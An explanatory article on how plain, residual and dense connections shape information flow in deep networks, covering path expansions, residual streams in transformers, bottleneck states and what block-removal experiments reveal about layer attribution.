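# Skip connections and the flow of information across layers: what they mean for interpreting deep networks

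## What are plain, residual and dense connections?

A deep neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through many layers. In a plain network, each layer receives only the output of the layer just before it. Most networks today also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past one or more later layers. The two main kinds are residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running sum, and dense connections, which give every later layer separate access to every earlier output. Researchers first added skip connections because very deep networks did not train well without them. But the way layers are connected also determines the routes by which an early layer can affect the output, and therefore what it means to say that a layer is responsible for the network's answer.

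### Layers, logits and gradients

A layer takes in a list of numbers and returns another list. Typically it multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output is the network's representation of the input at that depth. In an image network, the numbers form grids called channels, and each channel records where in the image some pattern occurs.

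At the end, the network computes one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories has 1,000 logits. A language model has one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The weights start random. A training algorithm runs the network on examples and measures how wrong the outputs are with a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The algorithm shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times until the weights stop changing. It computes the gradient backwards from the output through the links between layers, so those links affect learning as well as prediction.

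### The three wirings

Write $h_0$ for the representation that enters the first layer, $f_l$ for the computation in layer $l$, and $h_l$ for the representation after it. With three layers, the wirings look like this:

| Wiring | Three-layer example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | input → layer 1 → layer 2 → layer 3 → output | $h_l = f_l(h_{l-1})$ |
| Residual | input → add layer 1's output → add layer 2's output → add layer 3's output → output | $h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})$ |
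| Dense | layer 1 reads the input; layer 2 reads the input and layer 1; layer 3 reads the input, layer 1 and layer 2 | $h_l = f_l([h_0, h_1, \dots, h_{l-1}])$ |

In a plain network, layer 3 can use only the information about the input that layers 1 and 2 have preserved. If layer 1 detects an edge in the picture and layer 3 uses that edge, layer 2 has to carry it through in its output.

A residual connection removes that chore. The old representation carries over by itself and $f_l$ only has to compute a change to it. If $f_l$ returns zero, the representation passes through untouched. In practice $f_l$ often contains more than one layer, and the word "block" covers whatever a single skip passes over. Applying the formula again and again gives a sum, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*:

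$$h_L = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + \dots + f_L(h_{L-1})$$

If we ignore its nonlinear steps, a plain network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, and the gradient at an early layer is likewise multiplied by the matrices of the later layers. In a residual network, the gradient at an early layer is the sum of a term that comes straight back from the output and another that comes through the blocks, so it need not vanish even when the weights in the blocks are tiny. A signal can go through each block or around it, so each added block doubles the number of routes through the network.

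The square brackets in the dense formula stand for concatenation, which places the earlier outputs side by side instead of adding them. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) introduced this design for images as DenseNet in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*. A network with $L$ layers has $L(L+1)/2$ direct connections instead of $L$. Each layer can be very narrow because it only has to add something new. In one of their networks, the first layer of a densely connected stretch takes in 16 channels and every layer contributes 12 more, so the tenth layer takes in 124 channels and outputs 12. Outputs can be concatenated only if their grids are the same size, and image networks shrink their grids with depth. DenseNet therefore has several densely connected stretches with ordinary layers between them, and a layer has full access only to the earlier outputs in its own stretch.

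### Why plain networks were not enough

In principle, a deeper network should be able to reach a training error at least as low as a shallower one's. If we add 36 layers to a trained 20-layer network, and each new layer just copies its input, the resulting 56-layer network makes exactly the same predictions.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that adding layers to a plain network can raise its error, which they call the degradation problem. They trained plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and the 56-layer network had the higher error even on the pictures used to train it. This rules out overfitting, where a network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The deeper network could match the shallower one if its extra layers passed their input through unchanged,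 but training fails to find a solution that good.

The comparison on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 categories, is cleaner because the skip connections added no weights. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the plain network's error from 27.94% to 28.54%, but lowered the residual network's error from 27.88% to 25.03%. At 18 layers, the skip connections barely changed the final error, though training converged faster.

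It is less clear why plain networks degrade. A common explanation is the vanishing gradient, which shrinks towards zero on its way back through many layers. He and colleagues thought this unlikely in their case, because their networks rescaled the activations after each layer and the gradients they measured were of normal size. Training three times as long did not help. Orhan and Pitkow later argued in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) that plain networks have many weight settings where some weights stop mattering individually, for instance because two units have become identical, and that learning slows down near these settings. A skip gives each unit a distinct input, which stops units from becoming identical. To test whether skips do more than provide a good starting point, they chose initial weights that cancelled the skips, and the residual network still trained nearly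 as well. They present their account as only part of the explanation.

Residual connections do not always eliminate degradation. In the simplified networks of *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss about 3.5 times worse with plain connections and about 1.5 times worse with residual connections.

A few months before the residual network, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) had proposed a gated kind of skip in *Training Very Deep Networks*. Their highway networks compute

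$$h_l = T_l \cdot f_l(h_{l-1}) + (1 - T_l) \cdot h_{l-1}$$

where the gate $T_l$ is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from its input. At 0 the layer copies its input, at 1 it behaves like a plain layer, and the setting can differ from one input to the next. On handwritten digits, a 100-layer highway network reached a training loss more than a hundred times lower than a plain network of similar size. A residual network is what one gets by giving the two terms separate gates and fixing both at 1.

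In 2016, He and colleagues tested several kinds of skip connection on a 110-layer image classifier. The error was 6.61% with unmodified skips, 8.70% with the best highway-style gates, and 12.35% with both the skip and the block halved. They concluded that multiplying the signal on the skip makes training harder, even if it makes the network more capable in theory, as gates seem to do because they can learn to imitate a fixed skip. This is good evidence for image classifiers of that size, and it is part of the reason the plain sum became the default.

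### One formula for all three

The three wirings are closer than their formulas suggest. Let $v_0$ be the input representation and $v_i$ the output of layer or block $i$ on its own, before anything adds it to a sum. Then layer $l$ begins by computing

$$\sum_{i=0}^{l-1} W_{l,i}\, v_i$$

where $W_{l,i}$ is the matrix of weights with which layer $l$ reads source $i$. In a plain network every term is zero except the latest, $i = l-1$. In a residual network layer $l$ has one matrix $W_l$ and applies it to the sum, which is the same as applying it to every source and adding the results. In a dense network each $W_{l,i}$ can differ, because multiplying a concatenated list by one wide matrix is the same as giving each part of the list its own smaller matrix.

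Suppose the input is 2, layer 1 outputs 3 and layer 2 outputs −1. A plain third layer with weight 0.5 computes 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. A residual layer with the same weight computes 0.5 × (2 + 3 − 1) = 2. A dense layer might use the weights 0.5, 0 and −2 to compute 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, ignoring layer 1. The residual layer can't ignore layer 1 here because it receives only the sum.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2017) derived this relation in *Dual Path Networks* by looking at what each layer passes to later ones. They show that a residual network is a dense network in which each layer passes the same features to every later layer. They argue that this sharing makes it hard for a residual network to extract new features from an old output, while a dense network may extract the same feature several times.

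DenseNet applies the ReLU to each earlier output separately, before the weights mix them, while a residual network applies it to their sum. For example, if two earlier outputs are 3 and −4, applying the ReLU to each gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Adding them first gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. So the common formula describes which earlier outputs each layer receives, and with which weights, but setting a real DenseNet's weights equal is not enough to turn it into a residual network.

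### Transformers and the residual stream

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections throughout. It holds one representation for each token, which starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token. Attention sublayers, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward sublayers, which process each token's representation separately. Each sublayer has its own residual connection, so it counts as one block. GPT-3 has 96 pairs of sublayers, or 192 blocks.

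*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum of the embedding and all block outputs so far the residual stream. Blocks read from the stream and add to it, but the stream itself does no processing. In large models, it has up to tens of thousands of numbers per token. This width makes residual connections less different from dense ones, because two blocks can write to different directions in the stream, and a later block can then read one and ignore the other even though it receives only the sum. However, nothing guarantees that blocks will use separate directions.

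How literally the stream is a sum depends on where the network normalises. Layer normalisation takes a list of numbers, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. There are two places to put it:

- Post-norm, the original arrangement: $h_l = \mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1}))$
- Pre-norm: $h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1}))$, with one more normalisation just before the logits

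Post-norm rescales the whole stream at every block, so an early contribution may be rescaled dozens of times before it reaches the output. Pre-norm rescales only the copy that a block reads, without rescaling the stream itself. The original residual network for images also altered the whole stream at every block, by applying a ReLU after each addition. He and colleagues moved this ReLU inside the block in 2016.

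Pre-norm became more common than post-norm because it is easier to train. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a post-norm transformer has large gradients near the output at the start of training, so it needs a warm-up period of very small steps. Without warm-up, a post-norm model translating German to English scored 8.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with about 34 with warm-up. Pre-norm models without warm-up did about as well as post-norm models with it.

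The drawback is that nothing limits the size of the residual stream. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), modern models use pre-norm, and each layer's share of the stream shrinks because the stream grows with depth. Some recent designs depart from the single sum, partly for this reason. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) describes hyper-connections as keeping several streams, with learned weights for reading, writing and mixing. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) lets each layer control how much of each earlier output it reads.

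### Ablation and layer attribution

Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, to see what changes and so learn what the component does. Srivastava and colleagues did this in 2015 and called it lesioning. They closed all the gates in one layer of a trained highway network, so that the layer copied its input, and measured the error again.

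Setting a layer's output to zero has a different effect in each kind of network. In a plain network, it stops all information about the input from reaching later layers. In a residual network, zeroing a block's output removes only that block's contribution, and the rest of the stream passes to later blocks. In a dense network, later layers lose that layer's output but still receive the outputs of the other earlier layers directly.

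Layer attribution means assigning each layer a share of the responsibility for a given output, such as the label "cat" on a particular photograph. This is hard in a plain network because the last layer computes the logits, but its result depends on every earlier layer. In a residual network, the final representation is a sum with one term per block, so one can measure what each term added to the "cat" logit. These measurements don't fully separate the blocks' responsibility, though, because the term from block 30 depends on what block 3 put into the stream.

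Saying that a layer produced a prediction could mean that the layer's own output raised the winning logit, that the network would have answered differently without the layer, or that the answer first became readable in the representation just after it. A layer can meet one of these criteria but not another. For example, a block that detects whiskers may add nothing directly to the "cat" logit, while all the later blocks that do add to it rely on the whisker detection.

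## By which routes does an early layer reach the output?

A path is a route from a network's input to its output. In a residual network, each path goes through some blocks and skips the others. Listing the paths shows how much of an early layer's influence reaches the output directly and how much goes through later blocks first.

### Counting the paths

A plain network with three layers computes $f_3(f_2(f_1(h_0)))$. It has one path, which goes through every layer, so layer 1 affects the output only through layers 2 and 3.

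Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, unrolled a residual network by substituting each block's formula into the next. With three blocks this gives

$$\begin{aligned} h_3 &= h_2 + f_3(h_2) \\ &= [h_1 + f_2(h_1)] + f_3(h_1 + f_2(h_1)) \\ &= [h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))] + f_3(h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))) \end{aligned}$$

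In the last line $h_0$ appears eight times, once for each path. A network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and we can label each one with $n$ binary digits, using 1 for each block the path goes through and 0 for each block it skips. Path 101 goes through blocks 1 and 3 and skips block 2.

The length of a path is the number of blocks it goes through. A network with $n$ blocks has $\binom{n}{k}$ paths of length $k$, so the lengths follow a binomial distribution. One path skips every block, one goes through all of them, and most go through about $n/2$. In a network of 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths go through between 19 and 35 blocks.

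For an example in numbers, let each block multiply its input by a constant: $f_1(h) = 0.5h$, $f_2(h) = -0.4h$ and $f_3(h) = 0.2h$. With plain connections, an input $x$ comes out as 0.5 × (−0.4) × 0.2 = −0.04$x$. With residual connections, each block adds its result to what it received, so the output is 1.5 × 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.08$x$. Multiplying out (1 + 0.5)(1 − 0.4)(1 + 0.2) gives one term per path:

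| Path length | Contributions, as multiples of $x$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 (block 1), −0.4 (block 2), 0.2 (block 3) | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.2 (blocks 1 and 2), 0.1 (blocks 1 and 3), −0.08 (blocks 2 and 3) | −0.18 |
| 3 | −0.04 (all three) | −0.04 |
| All | | 1.08 |

The plain network's only path remains as the last of the eight and the smallest in magnitude. Block 1 now has four routes to the output. It contributes 0.5$x$ directly, and −0.2$x$, 0.1$x$ and −0.04$x$ through later blocks. Since a path through two blocks depends on both of them, the table doesn't yet show how much of the output to attribute to each block.

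A dense network with three layers has the same eight routes if its output reads the input and all three layers, because a signal can visit any selection of the layers in order. But each link has its own weight. Counting the links into the output there are ten, where the residual network has three constants. Suppose we start with weights that reproduce the residual network and then set to zero the weight with which layer 2 reads layer 1. This closes the two paths that run from layer 1 into layer 2, worth −0.2$x$ and −0.04$x$, and the output rises to 1.32$x$. The residual network has no setting that closes only those two. Setting $f_2$ to zero closes all four paths through block 2 and gives 1.8$x$. (With a wide residual stream a block can do something similar, by ignoring the directions that block 1 writes to.)

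### Which paths carry the gradient

The number of paths is a poor guide to how much each one matters. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) defines effective depth as the plain average of the path lengths. Two layers in a chain have an effective depth of 2, and adding a skip around both reduces it to (2 + 0)/2 = 1. By that definition, a residual network's effective depth is always half its number of layers. The average gives every path the same weight, even when one carries almost nothing and another carries nearly everything.

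Veit and colleagues weighed the paths by gradient instead. They took a trained image classifier with 110 layers in 54 blocks and ran a batch of images forward through the whole network. On the backward pass, they picked $k$ blocks at random, sent the gradient only through the residual branch in those blocks and only through the skip connection in the others, and measured the gradient that reached the input. They did this 1,000 times for each path length $k$. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with $k$. They then multiplied the average gradient for each length by the number of paths of that length.

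Almost all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of all paths. Very short paths each carry a lot of gradient, but there are few of them. Paths of the typical length, 27 blocks, carry so little each that their total is small despite their huge number.

We can check that this is plausible with a simple model. If each of $n$ blocks passes on a fraction $r$ of the gradient, the total gradient through paths of length $k$ is proportional to $\binom{n}{k} r^k$, which peaks near $k = n \cdot r/(1+r)$. With 54 blocks and $r = 0.25$, the peak is at about 11 blocks, the middle of the reported range.

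Multiplying the size of one path's gradient by the number of paths assumes that the gradients all point the same way. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the sum of $N$ of them is only about $\sqrt{N}$ times as large as one. Everett (2026) argues in *Transforming Rank* that the gradients partly cancel in this way before training, when the blocks are still nearly independent. In the simple model, the peak then falls from 11 blocks to 3. Training may align the gradients, so the peak for a trained network could lie between these values. The exact figure of 10 to 34 layers is therefore less certain than the finding that short paths dominate, which Everett also gets for untrained networks of 48 feed-forward blocks.

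To test whether training needs the long paths at all, Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only 23 of its 54 blocks, chosen at random for each batch. This kept the paths short, at 11.5 blocks on average. The error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for normal training, which is not a significant difference. This suggests that training can do without long paths. But leaving out random blocks during training can improve a network for other reasons. In results that Huang and colleagues collected, a similar procedure called stochastic depth lowered the error of a 110-layer residual network from 6.41% to 5.23%. A similar benefit here could have hidden some harm from losing the long paths.

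### How the balance shifts

The balance between short and long paths depends on how large each block's effect is compared with the skip. A path through $k$ blocks is multiplied by that ratio $k$ times, so a small change in the ratio has a large effect on long paths. Doubling all three constants in the example doubles the sum for paths of length 1, quadruples the sum for length 2, and multiplies the longest path by eight, from −0.04$x$ to −0.32$x$.

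In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) argue that training shifts this balance towards longer paths. They use a spin-glass model from physics, in which paths of length $r$ have a weight proportional to $\binom{p-1}{r-1}\beta^r$, where $p$ is the network's depth and $\beta$ grows with the size of the network's weights. In a deep network, nearly all the path weight falls on paths whose length is close to $\beta/(1+\beta)$ times the depth. With a common initialization, $\beta$ equals the share of ReLUs that let a signal through. If that share is one half, most of the path weight before training is on paths about one third as long as the network is deep.

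On this account, they get longer mostly because of batch normalisation, which divides a layer's activations by their standard deviation over a batch of examples and multiplies them by a learned scale. As the short paths approach their best performance, the gradient from longer paths dominates and increases the scales, which strengthens the long paths further. Littwin and Wolf saw the scales grow in a 10-layer network trained to distinguish 50 clusters of random points. Without batch normalisation, the weights grew instead.

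A cautious reader might not rely heavily on this result, because the model treats each ReLU as a random switch and assumes that the weights recur evenly throughout the network, and the experiment tracked the scales but didn't measure the paths. Even if the result holds, it doesn't contradict Veit and colleagues. They measured a trained network, whose paths may have lengthened during training and still been short compared with 54 blocks.

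In transformers, the position of the normalisation also matters. With pre-norm, the residual stream grows with depth (roughly as the square root of depth at the start of training, as Everett shows), so more of the gradient goes around the later blocks. Post-norm keeps the ratio of block to skip constant. At 384 blocks, the paths through exactly one block had a combined effect 14 times that of the pure skip path with post-norm, and 2.4 times with pre-norm.

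### What nonlinear blocks do to the path view

The three-block example splits into eight terms because its blocks only multiply, but real blocks do more than that. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) raised this objection to *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). The unrolled formula is correct for any blocks, but reading it as separate paths requires splitting $f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))$ into $f_2(h_0) + f_2(f_1(h_0))$, which works only if $f_2$ is linear.

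With two blocks, $f_1(h) = 0.1h$ and $f_2(h) = h^2$, and an input of 1, block 1 adds 0.1. Block 2 then receives 1.1 and adds 1.21, so the output is 2.31. If we run each path separately, we get 1 for the skip, 0.1 for block 1, 1 for block 2, and 0.01 for block 1 followed by block 2, which add up to 2.11. The missing 0.2 is the cross term $2 \times 1 \times 0.1$ from squaring $1 + 0.1$, and no single path produces it. The sum from the previous section, with one term for the input and one for each block, is still exact for nonlinear blocks, but it has $n + 1$ terms rather than one for each of the $2^n$ paths.

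The gradient, by contrast, splits exactly into one term per path, as another NIPS reviewer noted. By the chain rule, the gradient through a residual network is the product of one factor per block, and each factor is 1 plus the block's slope at the input it received. In the example, the slope of $f_1$ is 0.1 and the slope of $f_2$ at 1.1 is 2.2. The product is 1.1 × 3.2 = 3.52, which equals 1 + 0.1 + 2.2 + 0.22, with one term for each path. The objection therefore does not apply to the gradient measurements of Veit and colleagues.

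Even so, the paths are not independent. The term 2.2 belongs to the path that skips block 1, but it would be 2 without block 1, because block 2 would receive 1 instead of 1.1. The split also holds only for small changes around one particular input.

A third reviewer doubted that the number of paths means much even in the linear case. The product $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)\cdots(1+x_n)$ has $2^n$ terms when expanded, but $n$ numbers determine all of them. This seems right. The expansion helps trace where influence flows, but the number of paths is not the number of separate models in the network.

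Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, worked out what replaces the simple paths when the blocks are nonlinear. If we multiply every block's output by a small number $\lambda$, the final representation is

$$h_0 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h_0) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} f_j'(h_0)\, f_i(h_0) + \dots$$

The term for two blocks is the slope of the later block at the original input times the earlier block's output, not the later block applied to that output, $f_j(f_i(h_0))$. In the example this is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, the amount that was missing. Adding it to the terms for the skip and the single blocks gives 2.30, and the last 0.01 comes from the curvature of $f_2$. Terms for longer paths involve higher and higher derivatives, which Dherin and Munn describe as much harder to interpret.

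### Jet expansions

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to recover separate paths in a nonlinear network while keeping track of the error. A jet is a Taylor approximation treated as a function. At order 0, it replaces a function with its value at a chosen point, called the centre. At order 1, it uses the tangent line there, and higher orders add curvature.

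To split up what block 2 does, they take each part of its input as a centre, approximate the block around each centre, and average the approximations with weights that add up to 1. The remainder is the difference between the block's true output and this average. In the example, the parts are 1 (from the skip) and 0.1 (from block 1), and the true output is 1.21. At the full input of 1.1, the tangent to $h^2$ at 1 gives 1.2, and the tangent at 0.1 gives 0.21. With equal weights, the average is 0.705 and the remainder is 0.505. With all the weight on the first centre, the remainder is only 0.01, but block 1's part then has no path of its own through block 2.

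For a network of $L$ blocks, repeating this at every block and at the normalisation before the logits yields $2^L$ paths plus a remainder. Together they always equal the network's output exactly. For a linear network, the method gives the earlier exact expansion.

However, the answer depends on the choice of centres, weights and order, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They call their expansions rewritings of the network, not approximations, and warn that the remainder need not disappear at higher orders. They compared the logits from some of their expansions with those of several GPT models on 100 sentences. The average cosine similarity was close to 1, so the two lists of logits pointed in nearly the same direction. But these were small expansions, around individual blocks or the stream at one depth, so the test provides little evidence about a full expansion into $2^L$ paths.

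They also used short paths to guess what particular components do. In the language model OLMo-7B, the path through one feed-forward sublayer favours adding "-ing" to the current word. When they ablated the components chosen this way, the matching logits fell every time, though by only 0.0001 for one attention head. Jet paths seem better for suggesting what a component might do than for measuring how much it contributes.

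### The bottleneck state

All the paths through a residual network meet at every addition. Block 10 and the skip around it both take only $h_9$, the sum after block 9, as input. All the information about the network's input that reaches later blocks must therefore pass through $h_9$. A set of activations like this is called a bottleneck state.

In the three-block example, blocks 2 and 3 together multiply whatever they receive by 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. If $h_1$ is 3, the output is 2.16, whether the 3 came from an input of 2 or someone overwrote $h_1$ by hand.

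In a plain network, each layer's output is a bottleneck state. In a residual network, the bottleneck state is the sum of a block's input and its output, so the block's output alone is only part of it. Activations inside a block are also only part of the state, because the skip carries the rest of the stream past them. In a dense network, no single output is enough. After layer 2, for example, later layers still receive the input and the outputs of layers 1 and 2 separately, so the bottleneck state is all three together.

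Huang and colleagues describe a DenseNet's collected outputs as a global state. Each layer adds a little to it, and later layers can read it without intermediate layers copying it forward. However, the ordinary layers between densely connected blocks shrink this collection, and in the compressed version of the network they also halve the number of channels. All of the next block's input passes through these transition layers. One of the paper's ImageNet networks has blocks of 6, 12, 24 and 16 layers, with three such transitions between them.

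These routes determine where we have to look for information. Suppose we want to know whether a network still represents the colour of a car halfway through. In a plain or residual network, if the colour is absent from the state at that depth, no later layer can use it. In a dense network, a later layer may still read the colour from layer 2 even if it is absent from the latest layer's output, so we would have to check every earlier output that later layers can read. Absence is hard to establish even in a residual network, because a simple test may miss information that later blocks can decode.

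### Where to look in a transformer

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states that in a standard pre-norm transformer, the residual stream is the only channel between components, both across layers and across token positions. Each token has its own stream, so the bottleneck state at a given depth consists of the streams at all positions together.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the residual stream at a given layer determines the probabilities for the next token. They checked this by patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. They gave a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, the question "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced its residual stream at one layer with the stream from a question about the capital of Australia. The model answered "Canberra", with exactly the probabilities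 it gave when asked about Australia directly. This happened at each of the model's 30 layers and at all 24 layers of a second model. The result follows from how the layers are connected, so a different one would have suggested an error.

While generating text, a transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, called keys and values, so that attention doesn't have to compute them again. Qasim and colleagues showed that one can recompute these keys and values exactly from the residual stream at the same layer, so storing them doesn't give early tokens a second route for influencing later ones. In layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, recomputing the keys also requires each token's position within the window.

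The stream at a single token does not hold all the information the model is using, although researchers often examine only the last token, where the model makes its prediction. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives an example from a Llama model working out days of the week. Patching 4,096 pairs of prompts showed that the answer appears at the last token only after about layer 18. Before that, the starting day could be isolated only at its own token. Someone who looked only at the last token in layer 10 might conclude that the network no longer held the starting day.

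Some newer transformers no longer pass all information between layers through a single stream. Attention residuals, as *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) describes them, keep the earlier outputs as separate sources, so overwriting the latest output leaves the older ones available, as in a dense network. The model has to hold all of them in memory. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a version that needs less memory because it stores one sum for each completed group of layers, along with the embedding and a running sum for the current group. To determine everything that happens afterwards in such a model, one would have to replace all of these sums at every token.

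## What happens when a layer is removed?

If a layer is essential, the network should make more mistakes without it. Researchers have found that most layers of a residual network can be removed individually with little change in the average error, while a plain network, which has no skip connections, stops working when it loses a layer. But the result depends on the layer, the task and how the damage is measured, and we can infer less from it about individual predictions than it seems.

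### Removing blocks from image networks

Veit and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a residual network with 54 blocks and a plain 15-layer network based on the VGG design. After training, they removed one layer or block at a time and measured the error again without retraining. In the residual network, they removed only the block's own computation and kept the skip connection. In the plain network, the next layer received the output of the layer before the missing one.

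Removing any one layer from VGG reduced it to guessing, which gives an error of 90% with ten classes. In the residual network, removing a single block had no noticeable effect in most cases. The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, which shrink the image grid. Removing one of these raised the error modestly. A 66-block residual network trained on ImageNet behaved similarly, though removing its downsampling blocks had a larger effect.

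They also removed several randomly chosen blocks at once. The error rose gradually as more were removed, from about 6% for the intact network to around 20% with 10 of the 54 blocks gone, and performance fell severely with 20 gone. Removing several blocks together can therefore do a lot of damage even when removing any one of them alone has almost no effect.

A third experiment swapped random pairs of blocks, which put some blocks that normally work on late representations ahead of blocks that work on early ones. Error again rose smoothly as the new order differed more from the original. The networks needed no special training to tolerate these changes. A network trained with stochastic depth, which leaves out random blocks during training, was only slightly more robust to losing a block.

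### Was the comparison fair?

The share of the network removed can't explain the result. One layer is a fifteenth of VGG and one block is only a fifty-fourth of the residual network, but the residual network still classified about 80% of the images correctly after losing almost a fifth of its blocks.

The role of normalisation is less certain. Every block of the residual network begins with batch normalisation. Veit and colleagues describe it as typical of plain networks too, but they don't say whether their VGG had it. If it didn't, removing a layer may have changed the scale of the activations as well as their content. Normalisation probably wouldn't have preserved VGG's accuracy, though, because it corrects only the scale. Layer 8 was trained on the channels of layer 7, and the same channels in layer 6 generally represent other patterns.

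The networks also differ in how they change the shape of the representation. Veit and colleagues gave every VGG layer 128 channels so that they could remove any layer. Their residual network changes shape twice, using projections, which are small layers on the skip that convert the old shape to the new one. They kept these projections when they removed a block, and they did not reorder the downsampling blocks. The tests therefore left out some of the layers most likely to be indispensable.

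In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) removed single blocks from four residual networks. In the two with projections, no removal had a drastic effect. In the two without them, removing any of the first few blocks was catastrophic, especially the very first. That block added a change up to twice as large as the representation it received, while later blocks made much smaller changes. Some layers seem to have to transform the input heavily. Projections can do this, which would then make the individual blocks dispensable. Without projections, the first blocks have to do it, and the skip connection around a removed block doesn't make up for its loss.

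The comparison is still good evidence that residual connections make most blocks dispensable, since no other difference between the networks seems able to explain such a large gap. But it does not rule out that some individual layers are necessary.

### An ensemble of shallow networks?

Veit and colleagues think a residual network behaves like an ensemble of its paths. An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs are combined, for example by averaging, and it can lose a member without much harm. Removing a block from a residual network cuts only the half of the paths that go through it, whereas removing a layer from VGG cuts its only path.

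Removing 10 of 54 blocks leaves $2^{44}$ of $2^{54}$ paths, or about a thousandth. (Veit and colleagues put it at a millionth, which appears to be a slip.) They reply that the loss falls mostly on long paths, which carry little gradient. If $d$ of $n$ blocks are gone, the fraction of paths of length $x$ that remain is

$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$$

Removing 10 of 54 blocks leaves 34% of the paths through 5 blocks, 8% of those through 11, and 1.5% of those through 17. Short paths survive more often, but even among the path lengths that carry most of the gradient, the large majority of paths are gone. The surviving paths would therefore have to be very redundant for the network to work as well as it does after the removal.

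In practice, the early blocks and the downsampling blocks matter more than the others, even though path counting predicts that all blocks matter equally, since each lies on exactly half the paths.

Reviewers of the paper by Veit and colleagues raised further objections. One pointed out that it never defines "ensemble". Another offered the simpler explanation that removing a block changes little because its output is small compared with the sum, and had checked this in their own experiments. The same reviewer noted that the members of an ensemble could all vote the same way, in which case the ensemble would survive the loss of any member only because that member had contributed nothing new.

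### Or repeated refinement of one estimate?

The other explanation comes from Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They divide a network into stages, groups of consecutive blocks whose outputs have the same shape. On their account, the first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the remaining blocks refine that estimate without replacing the features, so a feature that stands for "fur" after the first block still does after the last. Removing a block therefore gives the next one a noisier version of the same features, which it can still use. Blocks in the same stage are also partly interchangeable, because they all read and write the same features.

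Let $a^k$ be a feature's value after block $k$ and $A$ the value it is converging to. Greff and colleagues assume that the estimates are right on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[a^k - A] = 0$ for every block in the stage. Subtracting the equation for block $k-1$ from the one for block $k$ gives $\mathbb{E}[a^k - a^{k-1}] = 0$, so the change a block makes must average zero over the data. This would answer a reviewer's question. If a block added the same shift to every input, later blocks would come to rely on the shift, and removing the block should do damage. The experiments show no such damage.

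They tested the assumption on a 50-layer residual network with 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The average error of the estimates was close to zero in the first three stages but not in the fourth, and within each stage the spread of the errors shrank from one block to the next. This shrinking is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody knows the true $A$, so the value at the end of the stage presumably stands in for it, and even a random walk gets closer to its own end point, on average, with every step.

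Jastrzębski and colleagues gave refinement a different meaning, in terms of the loss $\mathcal{L}$. If block $i$ makes a small change, then

$$\mathcal{L}(h_i + F_i(h_i)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + F_i(h_i) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i}$$

where $F_i(h_i)$ is the block's output. Training lowers the loss, so it should push blocks towards outputs that make the last term negative, meaning that they point against the gradient. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the angle and found that it was on the expected side for every block, most clearly for the later ones. The alignment was loose, with a cosine of about −0.1 for the last blocks of the 110-layer network, where −1 would be exactly opposite. Those blocks mainly changed the outcome for borderline images, where a shift of less than 10% in probability was enough to flip the answer.

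### Which explanation fits better?

Both accounts predict that removing or swapping blocks does mild, gradual damage, so the original experiments can't distinguish between them. The location of the damage favours the refinement account, because a later block can improve a rough estimate but can't easily make up for a missing first estimate or a missing change of shape.

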